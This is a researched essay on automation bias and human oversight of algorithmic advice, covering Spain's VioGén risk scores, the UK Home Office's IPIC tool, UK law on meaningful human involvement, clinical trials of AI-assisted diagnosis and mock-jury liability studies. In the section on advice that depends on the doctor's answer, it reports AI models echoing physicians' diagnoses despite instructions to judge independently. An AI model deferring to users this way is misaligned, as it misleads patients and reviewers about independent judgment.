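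The judge in Seville gave the score as a reason for refusing the order, whereas the trial judge in Loomis later said the scores had made no difference. The Seville case is therefore better evidence that a score affected a decision, though the judge might have refused the order on the husband's clean record alone. But the reason was hard for Escarraman to contest, because the ministry keeps the scoring formula secret.

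A low score can affect several decisions in turn. In 2018, a judge refused to bar a father in Castellón from seeing his two young daughters, partly because of a low score. The father later killed them. When Hemid's brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer replied that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Other judges say they rely less on the score. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, who hears gender violence cases in Málaga, told the BBC that she sometimes issues restraining orders for women with low scores and sometimes finds that women with high scores are not in danger.

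The ministry says it is an "incontestable fact" that VioGén has helped to reduce violence against women. By its figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007. This is weak evidence for the score itself, because the tool was part of a wider programme under a 2004 law on gender violence. Juan José López-Ossorio, who helped create VioGén, points out that women are much safer once they are under police protection. That is a good argument for protecting women who report abuse, but it does not show that the formula allocates protection well.

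An independent audit could help to settle this. In 2018, the ministry did not approve Eticas's proposal to conduct one confidentially and for free. Eticas then made its own assessment from public information and interviews with survivors. López-Ossorio dismissed the assessment because it did not use VioGén's data, which is a fair objection, but the ministry controls that data.

The ministry has nevertheless changed the system. In 2019, it added a second calculation that estimates the risk of a lethal attack and can automatically raise a woman's risk level. The number of women rated high risk nearly doubled. A larger reform in 2025, VioGén 2, abolished the lowest level, according to Sanz Gallardo. It also required officers to collect more information about context in interviews and introduced personal protection plans. The extra information should give a later reviewer something to compare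 with the score.

None of these changes, as Sanz Gallardo describes them, requires officers to record their own view first. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies AI's influence on decisions, told The New York Times that people should state their decision before seeing the AI's. With VioGén, an officer could choose one of the levels after the interview, before the system calculates its own. This would take a few seconds and would replace the 95% with a count of how often officers changed their minds.

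### Accepting and rejecting in IPIC

IPIC uses what the Home Office calls business rules. Each rule includes or excludes cases that meet certain conditions and recommends the next action for staff to consider. Managers can narrow the results, which appear in order of priority. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained some of the training materials after a year of freedom of information requests. Its analysis, *Automating the hostile environment*, reports that the materials mention recommendations about immigration bail conditions, deportations and the EU Settlement Scheme, which let EU citizens already living in Britain stay after Brexit.

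The materials also show that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. In *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" that discourage scrutiny.

In a dispute over the release of documents, which the data protection regulator (the ICO) decided in its *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones, and that "there are no targets on levels of accept and rejects". Staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in the main casework system for it to take effect. The Home Office denied that IPIC recommends whether to grant an application or bail, and said that the tool only suggests which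 cases to work on next.

These accounts may be compatible. IPIC could recommend that staff consider deporting someone and leave the decision to a later stage. But choosing whom to consider is already a decision with consequences, just as a police force's choice of which street to patrol affects whom it arrests.

Officials have an incentive to accept recommendations even without targets. Suppose an official has 40 recommendations to review and needs three minutes to explain each rejection, but doesn't have to explain acceptances. Rejecting ten adds half an hour to the day's work. A tired official with a backlog might reject the clearly wrong recommendations and accept the doubtful ones without being told to.

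There are practical reasons to require officials to explain their decisions only when they reject a recommendation. Their explanations can help developers find rules that work badly, and limiting the requirement to rejections reduces paperwork. If officials accepted 95% of recommendations, explaining every decision would take twenty times as many explanations.

The drawback is that the rule produces the most detailed records in the cases where the advice had the least effect on the outcome. If an official accepts a recommendation to take enforcement action against a migrant, the migrant will probably want to know the reasons, but the official does not have to write any down. The official must give a written reason for rejecting the recommendation, when the migrant has much less cause to ask for one.

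An official who accepted a recommendation may have studied the case and agreed, or may have clicked without reading. VioGén's records are better in one respect, because the form preserves the officer's answers, which a reviewer can compare with the woman's account. Neither system records the official's unaided judgment.

The Home Office could improve its records with little extra work by requiring explanations for a random sample of acceptances. It already checks random samples of its data and rules once a year. If officials had to explain one acceptance in ten, and learned which one only after deciding, they could no longer be sure of avoiding an explanation by accepting. Like judges, they could still give reasons other than the ones they acted on. But an official who had not read the file would find it hard to write anything specific.

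### Whether having to justify a choice changes reliance

Psychologists have tested whether people use automated advice more carefully when they have to answer for the result. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave participants simulated flight tasks and an automated aid. They looked for two kinds of error: missing a problem because the aid did not report it, and following the aid's instruction when more reliable information contradicted it. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors.

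This supports holding people accountable, but not in the way IPIC does. The participants had to answer for how well they did, whether or not they followed the aid. An IPIC official has to write an explanation only after disagreeing with a recommendation, so the duty gives officials no reason to examine one they are about to accept.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed many experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when people know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it, and don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also care about how they reached the decision, not only about the outcome. When people know the audience's view, they often adopt it to save effort.

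IPIC seems to meet few of these conditions. The official sees the recommendation first and has to explain only a rejection. The recommendation also comes from the department's own rules, so the official could easily take it for the department's view. The research suggests that the unequal duty increases acceptance, though neither work tested a duty of this kind. The Home Office could test this effect by requiring explanations for both choices in some randomly selected offices. If officials there rejected more recommendations, and a reviewer unaware of the experiment agreed with the extra rejections, the current rule would be causing overreliance.

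### Meaningful human involvement

British law gives people extra protection against significant decisions that a machine makes alone. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose main provisions on this subject took effect on 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The person affected is then entitled to information about the decision, and must be able to comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. These safeguards do not apply if an official's involvement was meaningful, so whether a person gets them can depend on what the official did before clicking "accept".

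According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the regulator describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter limits remain for solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These limits matter for IPIC because it processes data about migrants' health and vulnerabilities.

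The Act does not define "meaningful" in detail. It requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. This is similar to asking how much the advice contributed, which nobody can tell if the person accepted it without explaining why. The government can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case.

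The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. For them, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" it. IPIC would easily pass that test because officials can accept or reject what it recommends. The general test seems to require officials to make some real use of that choice. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says that a person's part must be active, not a token gesture or "rubber stamp". The regulator consulted on more detailed draft guidance until 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026).

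Privacy International filed a complaint with the regulator on 18 August 2025, before the new rules took effect. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* summarises its objections, which include secrecy, excessive use of data and inadequate human review. The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which helps officials decide whether migrants should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Reviewers can accept or reject its recommendation, but an automatically generated "harm score" sets the minimum time a person must wear the tag. Privacy International considers this score a solely automated decision. This argument is stronger than the one about IPIC, because no human seems to make a choice at that step.

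The ICO had accepted in the 2024 dispute that IPIC was not an automated decision-making tool. That does not settle the complaint, because the earlier case concerned access to documents, and the ICO relied on the Home Office's explanations and user guides. Those are not good evidence of how carefully officials review recommendations in practice.

Privacy International wants the regulator to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in both tools, or at least to make their use comply with the law. At the end of May 2026, Privacy International's page on the complaint listed no decision.

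## Clinical trials of when doctors see the AI's advice

A Spanish police officer who chose a risk level before seeing VioGén's would leave a record of what the score changed. Hospitals could ask the same of physicians, but a better record would be a poor bargain if it led to worse diagnoses. Medicine has good evidence on whether it would, because researchers can test physicians on cases with known answers. In the clot case, the hospital could choose among three arrangements:

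1. With advice first, the physician sees the AI's 70% together with the patient's details and then decides. The file contains the score and the decision.
2. With own judgment first, the physician writes down 30%, sees the 70% and settles on 55%. The file contains all three numbers.
3. With independent judgments, the physician and the AI assess the patient separately, and a rule combines their answers. If the physician is against a scan and the AI recommends one, the rule might call in a second physician to decide. The file contains each judgment, and nobody has changed theirs because of the AI.

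### AI first or AI second

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that varied when 70 American physicians used AI. In a one-hour session, each physician worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and next steps. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing where they came from. One group of 27 physicians used a customised version of GPT-4 from the start. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as search engines, then gave the AI their answers, read its opinion and kept or revised what they had written.

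| Answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians who answered first, before the AI's opinion | 75% |
| The same physicians, after the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Physicians who used the AI from the start | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from an advantage of 1.7 points for answering first to one of 7.6 points for seeing the AI first, so the trial doesn't rule out that answering first lowers scores substantially. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better, and chance is a less likely explanation (interval 1.1% to 16%). The groups also differed in more than order. Physicians who answered first got a summary of where their opinion and the AI's agreed and differed, which was optional for the others.

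When physicians answered before seeing the AI's opinion, their scores before and after could be compared. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores rose after the AI's opinion in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The same count is impossible for the group that saw the AI's opinion first, because they gave no earlier answers to compare. The AI might have led those physicians away from good answers more often, as long as it also prevented more bad ones.

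Other evidence also slightly favors showing the advice first. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case on to the other. This result is only loosely relevant to having doctors answer before they see the advice, because handing on a case differs somewhat from writing down an answer and then revising it.

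### Advice that depends on the doctor's answer

Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it apparently did not. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% when it had not.

Giving the AI the physician's first answer undermines the record that this answer is supposed to create. If a physician writes that a clot is unlikely and the AI agrees after receiving that note, a reviewer would see two matching opinions, though the AI may only have repeated the physician's.

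In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured how a simulated physician's list of diagnoses affected the lists produced by eight AI models. They used 61 published cases and 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting. When the physician's list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models' own lists included it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Telling the model that the physician was uncertain recovered accuracy in the three models tested this way.

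The simplest way to keep the AI's opinion independent is to produce it before the AI receives the physician's answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, six physicians did not follow the procedure in every case. Some pasted in only the case and left out their own answers, which kept the AI's opinion independent. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording both preliminary judgments before sharing either, as a safeguard that still needs testing.

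### When the advice is wrong

The main medical argument for having physicians answer before they see the AI's advice is that it might protect them from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, suggests that they need this protection. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received advice that contained deliberate errors on three of the cases.

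Physicians who got the flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. These scores are averages over all six cases, but the advice contained errors in only three. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted the AI, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

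Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes deliberately wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The Pakistani trial did not require doctors to record an answer before seeing the AI's advice, so it measured the danger of misleading advice but not whether answering first reduces it. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested this more directly, though outside medicine. In this 2026 experiment, some trainee teachers recorded their own response to a classroom problem before seeing an AI's recommendation, and misleading advice swayed them less. Committing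 to an answer first could also make people reject good advice, and studies of physicians suggest that this is a real drawback.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues had 53 physicians diagnose difficult kidney cases before and after seeing GPT-5's suggestions. When a physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the physician corrected it in only 85 of 178 cases (48%). In Huang, Ling and colleagues' *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior endocrinologists had correction rates between 35% and 47%. One explanation, from In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, is that people responsible for a decision feel a need to contribute something of their own.

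Bentegeac and colleagues also report that wrong advice led doctors to change only one of 69 correct first answers to a wrong one. This may overstate how well they resisted wrong advice, because 69 is roughly the number of all correct first answers in the group, and GPT-5's advice was probably right in many of those cases.

Clinicians' first answers can also show that the AI was not to blame for an error. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians replaced 46 correct diagnoses with wrong ones after seeing the AI's output. The AI was correct in 33 of those cases. Without the first answers, a reviewer would see that the clinicians had overridden correct advice, but not that they had already made the correct diagnosis themselves.

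### How radiologists misweigh predictions

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied why accurate AI predictions often fail to help. They recruited 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes had only the X-ray and sometimes also had the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

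The experiment used three designs. In one, each radiologist worked under all four conditions but saw different patients in each. In another, each radiologist assessed the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that memories could fade. In the third, radiologists assessed patients first without the AI and then with it.

Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident or they were unsure, and less accurate when the AI was unsure or they were confident.

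Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two errors. Automation neglect means giving the AI's evidence too little weight compared with one's own. Signal dependence neglect means treating the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although it partly comes from the same X-ray that the radiologist has just read. A simplified version of their model shows how the errors combine:

final odds = starting odds × strength of own evidence × (strength of AI's evidence)^w

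The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely it is in patients with the condition than in patients without it. A w of 1 means the doctor gives the AI's evidence full weight, and a lower w means the doctor gives it too little, which is called automation neglect.

For example, suppose half of all patients like this one have the condition, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. A certain shadow is three times as likely in patients who have the condition. The radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 75%, which is odds of 3 to 1. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 75%. Its report adds no new evidence, so the radiologist's estimate should stay at 75%. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence multiplies 3 by 3 and gets odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Even a radiologist who gives the AI only half weight (w = 0.5) gets 3 × √3, or about 5.2 to 1, which is 84%.

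Automation neglect alone cannot make the AI's help harmful, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. But the help can be harmful if the person counts the same evidence twice. The weight of advice would not show this mistake, because it is undefined in this example.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best way to divide the work was to send most patients either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Team member Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol have also called for a clear separation of roles, according to the radiologists' society RSNA (2025). Such a division would make many decisions easy to explain, because either the radiologist or the AI would have made each one alone, but some patients would have no physician judge their X-ray.

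Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of assessments affected diagnostic quality, which gives some reassurance about having doctors commit to a first answer. However, they were checking their own method and did not set out to test whether this commitment helps or harms patients.

### Independent judgments and a tie-breaker

A hospital can use both a doctor's opinion and an AI's without asking anybody to weigh the AI's. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule for this, called the hybrid confirmation tree, in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

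Berger and colleagues applied the rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Four datasets were medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy, and the others included deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. For each case, they paired people who had judged it without AI advice, worked out what the rule would have decided, and compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

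The difference arose when the person and the AI disagreed:

| Disagreement | People who saw the advice | Tie-breakers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 34% switched to the AI's answer | 71% chose the AI's answer |
| AI wrong | 80% kept their own answer | 47% rejected the AI's answer |

Tie-breakers were much better at confirming correct AI answers but much worse at catching wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker rule was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice. The rule was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A hospital more worried about the AI's rare mistakes than its physicians' common ones might reasonably prefer to give advice as usual.

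If everyone's errors were independent, the rule's accuracy would follow from the accuracy of the people (p) and of the AI (a):

accuracy = pa + p²(1 − a) + p(1 − p)a

The three terms cover the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right, and only the AI is right. In the last two cases, the tie-breaker must also be right. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the total is 0.60 + 0.11 + 0.15, or about 86%. Real gains are smaller because people and AI systems tend to make mistakes on the same cases. In the table, tie-breakers were right less than half the time when the AI was wrong.

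The rule needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tie-breakers, since they would see only the disputed cases. But with two possible answers, the rule always gives the same result as a majority vote between two people and the AI, whereas the people with advice each decided alone. Some of the rule's advantage may therefore come from the extra person rather than from independence. A comparison with pairs of people who both saw the advice would separate these effects. The tie-breakers did not know that they were breaking ties, and real ones might take more care.

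A formula can combine independent judgments without a second person. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* gave the AI's judgment 70% of the weight when combining it with a junior doctor's and 50% when combining it with a senior doctor's. Senior doctors' accuracy was 96.8% alone and 98.1% when combined with the AI. In the clot case, where the physician's estimate is 30% and the AI's is 70%, these weights would give 58% for a junior physician and 50% for a senior one. The AI's influence is easy to state because the hospital has fixed it in advance. But a physician may disagree with the result and still have to explain it to the patient, and whoever chose the weights has helped to decide every case.

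The tie-breaking rule leaves an unusually clear record of what the AI changed. When the first physician and the AI agree, the AI has made no difference, because the physician's answer would have stood anyway. When they disagree and the second physician sides with the AI, the AI has changed the outcome by bringing in that physician. Each physician can also explain their own judgment without having to separate their reasons from the AI's influence.

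### Whether explanations of the system help

Most hospitals will probably keep showing physicians the AI's advice, so it matters whether an explanation of the system helps physicians tell good advice from bad. In a 2023 trial with written cases, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians recommendations from systematically biased models. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), the biased advice made diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

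Newer trials mostly use explanations in words and have had mixed results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation were 5.0 points more accurate, and those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but either of these smaller differences could be due to chance.

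The step-by-step format may explain only part of the radiologists' advantage, because its diagnoses were also more often correct. They were right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain output and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. The five-point difference between the step-by-step and plain outputs is only one case out of 20, but the radiologists' advantage over those with the plain output was only 7.2 points. Giving every group the same diagnoses and changing only the explanation would show how much the reasoning contributed.

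Citations can mislead physicians even when they examine them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. None of the AI's errors were planted. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the effect of the citations depended on whether the AI was right.

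| First answer and advice | A passage seemed to support the AI | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right | 93 of 121 adopted the AI's answer (77%) | 17 of 50 adopted it (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 8 of 23 kept their own answer (35%) | 23 of 25 kept it (92%) |

Physicians were more willing to follow the AI when the passages seemed to support its answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have rated the passages generously. Chanda and colleagues suspect that passages about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when they lack the evidence needed to answer the question.

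Explanations also did little to close the gap with independent judgments. Berger and colleagues compared their rule with 16 kinds of explained advice. The rule was more accurate in 11 comparisons, about equal in two, and less accurate in three. Those three all involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task at which people without AI did barely better than guessing. For dermatologists, advice with an explanation was no better than advice without one.

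Explanations seem most likely to help when physicians can check them against something they know. A radiologist can look for the mass mentioned in the reasoning, but a citation on the right topic may only look like evidence. The ratings that Chanda and colleagues collected may be more useful than the citations for reconstructing a physician's decision. If a file recorded the physician's first answer, the advice, and their judgment that a particular passage supported the advice, a reviewer would have some idea of why the physician changed the answer.

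### What a first answer costs, and whether it is unaided

In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first spent 57 seconds longer on each case than those who saw the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six who had departed from the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds (about 15% more time) and unlikely to be due to chance. Even so, 95% of those who answered first would use the tool in their daily job, compared with 96% of the others. However, physicians who volunteer for a study of AI are probably more patient with it than most.

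Patients may prefer doctors to make their own assessment before using AI, though this is slower. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants who read about medical consultations were wary of physicians who used AI for diagnosis, but not when the physician had first made an independent assessment. The use of AI had less effect on whether participants would follow the medical advice than on how wary they were of the physician.

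More seriously, the first answer may not show what the physician would have concluded without AI, because somebody who knows that advice is coming has less reason to think hard. Bentegeac and colleagues' trial offers a rare check because it also had a group of 44 physicians who got no AI advice. These physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases. Those who expected advice did so in only 25.4% of their first answers, and in 57.5% of their answers after seeing GPT-5's suggestions.

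In the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, AI advice raised physicians' accuracy 32 points above that of their first answers and 20 points above that of physicians without AI. The first answers of physicians who expected advice were therefore 12 points less accurate than the answers of physicians without AI, a gap the paper does not discuss. If the physicians who expected advice were saving effort, more than a third of the apparent improvement came from weak first answers. The gap could have other explanations, since the groups contained different people and those without AI had a median of 15 years' experience instead of 10.

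The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial showed no sign of putting less effort into their first answers. Those answers averaged 75%, close to the median of 74% that physicians without AI had scored on the same cases in an earlier trial. But these physicians were paid and a researcher led every session, whereas the participants in the kidney trial were unpaid. Tired physicians working unobserved may behave more like the unpaid participants.

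A hospital could check whether expecting advice affects physicians' first answers by telling them in advance that no advice will follow in a small random sample of low-risk cases. If they did better in those cases, their usual first answers would understate their unaided judgment. Even a careful first answer may reflect what the physician has learned from earlier AI advice, as it did for the people who judged faces. Agarwal and colleagues' design uses separate readings at least two weeks apart, so radiologists reading a case unaided don't expect advice to follow, but few hospitals could afford to have radiologists read everything twice.

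A careless first answer can make the AI look more influential than it was. Suppose the physician in the clot case writes 30% after a quick glance, but would have reached 55% after thinking carefully. Someone reading the record would then credit the AI with a scan that the physician would have ordered anyway. A physician who expects a jury to see the first answer might also distort it by writing whatever seems easiest to defend.

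## Mock juries and the radiologist who disagreed with the AI

A jury may see a physician's recorded first answer, and American researchers have begun to test how jurors would react to it. In their mock-jury experiments, members of the public read a short account of an invented lawsuit and decide individually whether the doctor was at fault. If jurors punish doctors for overriding an AI that turns out to be right, doctors have a reason to follow its advice even when they disagree with it.

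### A missed finding, with and without an AI

Michael Bernstein, who studies radiology at Brown University, led an experiment that appeared in the journal NEJM AI in June 2025. Its 1,334 participants, all adults in the United States, judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes the two cases. In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions:

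1. The account did not mention AI.
2. An AI had also missed the finding.
3. An AI had also missed the finding, and participants learned how often it is wrong when it reports nothing.
4. An AI had caught the finding, but the radiologist had disagreed with it.
5. An AI had caught the finding, the radiologist had disagreed with it, and participants learned how often its alarms are false.

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, yet in the bleed case, 72.9% of participants sided against the radiologist when the AI had caught the bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. In the cancer case, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

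When the account of the bleed did not mention AI, just over 56% sided against the radiologist. That share was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI was correct. It was only about six points lower when the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, and that difference could be due to chance. Brown University calls the added blame an "AI penalty".

Some of this penalty makes sense. If software found the bleed, the bleed was visible, and the radiologist overruled a warning about it. Both facts bear on whether the radiologist was careful. But the weight a warning deserves depends on how often the AI's warnings are right, and participants who read the fourth version did not know how often the AI raised false alarms. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that people tend to believe AI is more accurate than it is. Overruling the AI looks reckless to a juror who assumes it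 is nearly always right.

### What an error rate tells a juror

Suppose an AI checks 1,000 brain scans, 50 of which show a bleed.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| AI does not flag the scan | 5 | 905 | 910 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The false discovery rate is the share of the AI's flags that are wrong, here 45 of 90, or 50%. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged scans that contain a bleed, here 5 of 910, or about 0.5%. Both rates differ from the share of bleeds that the AI misses, which is 5 of 50, or 10%.

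Telling participants about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to one-third once participants knew the AI's false omission rate. Participants who knew how often the AI's flags were false were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had wrongly contradicted it. Bernstein explains that people have more sympathy for radiologists who disagree with AI when they learn that it makes mistakes.

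That explanation doesn't explain the extra leniency towards radiologists who had agreed with the AI. A low false omission rate makes an AI look good, so jurors may have reasoned that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see. This reasoning is risky, because the false omission rate is low whenever bleeds are rare. If the AI in the table missed half of the bleeds instead of a tenth, its false omission rate would still be only 2.7% (25 of 930). A juror who wants to know whether a bleed was hard to see should ask what share of bleeds the AI misses.

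A false discovery rate can mislead jurors too. A defence lawyer would want the jury to hear a rate of 50%, because it makes the AI sound poor. But it also means a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed, compared with one chance in 20 for scans in general. The patient's lawyer could fairly reply that a flag makes a bleed ten times as likely, and that a careful radiologist would examine such a scan very closely. Both lawyers would need figures from similar patients, because both error rates depend on how common bleeds are. Perhaps only the provider or the hospital has those figures.

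### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether the order of work matters. The preprint of their follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. Before giving t-PA, a stroke drug that can make bleeding worse, the hospital takes a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient gets the drug, suffers irreversible brain damage and sues.

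The 282 participants read one of two versions. In the single-read version, the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the double-read version, the radiologist interpreted it without the AI, then again after seeing the flag, and found no bleed either time.

Of the 142 people who read the single-read version, 106 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) who read the double-read version. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002), but with groups of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 33 percentage points. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist who read once, but the counts imply 41%.

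These participants decided only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, answering yes or no. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the researchers first told them that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances". To win a real lawsuit, a plaintiff would also have to prove that the mistake caused the injury.

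The 53% is close to the 56% who blamed the radiologist in the earlier experiment when no AI was involved. Reading the scan before seeing the flag may therefore remove the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI without reducing blame any further. The follow-up did not include a no-AI group, so this comparison relies on two separate experiments.

The researchers did not study why the double reading helped. Jurors may have rewarded effort, since looking twice seems more careful than looking once. They may have valued independence, because the radiologist had seen no bleed before any software was involved, which makes the later disagreement look less like stubbornness. Or the record may have helped by giving the radiologist something to point to besides a rejected warning. *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, suggests that a single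 reading may come across as passive deference to the machine. That explanation does not fit this case, because the radiologist who read once overruled the machine.

Hospitals would need to know which explanation is right, because each supports a different routine. If jurors reward effort, two readings after the flag should work just as well, and nobody would need to read without the AI. If they reward independence, the radiologist has to read before seeing the flag but may not need a full second reading. If they reward the record, an unrecorded first reading would not help. A larger experiment could compare these routines.

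The double reading is also weaker evidence of care than the jurors' answers suggest. In both versions the radiologist saw the flag and rejected it, so either file would show that the AI did not change the conclusion, but not how closely the radiologist looked at the scan after seeing the flag. A sceptical juror could hold the double reading against the radiologist, because it means the radiologist missed the bleed twice.

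A recorded first answer could also seriously hurt a doctor. Suppose a radiologist correctly reports a bleed, then withdraws the report after seeing that the AI found nothing, an error of a kind that Bernstein described to AJMC (2026). The file would show that the doctor gave up a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's output, which would give a patient's lawyer strong evidence of overreliance. It is unknown whether jurors would be lenient towards a double reading when the AI is wrong. So a hospital that wants first answers on file, whatever their effect on accuracy, can't promise its radiologists that the file will protect them.

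### Following the AI on a dose of chemotherapy

Older research seems more encouraging for doctors who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested a prediction by legal scholars that doctors would risk liability if they followed an AI's advice to depart from standard care. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses. Most of the people they excluded had failed comprehension checks.

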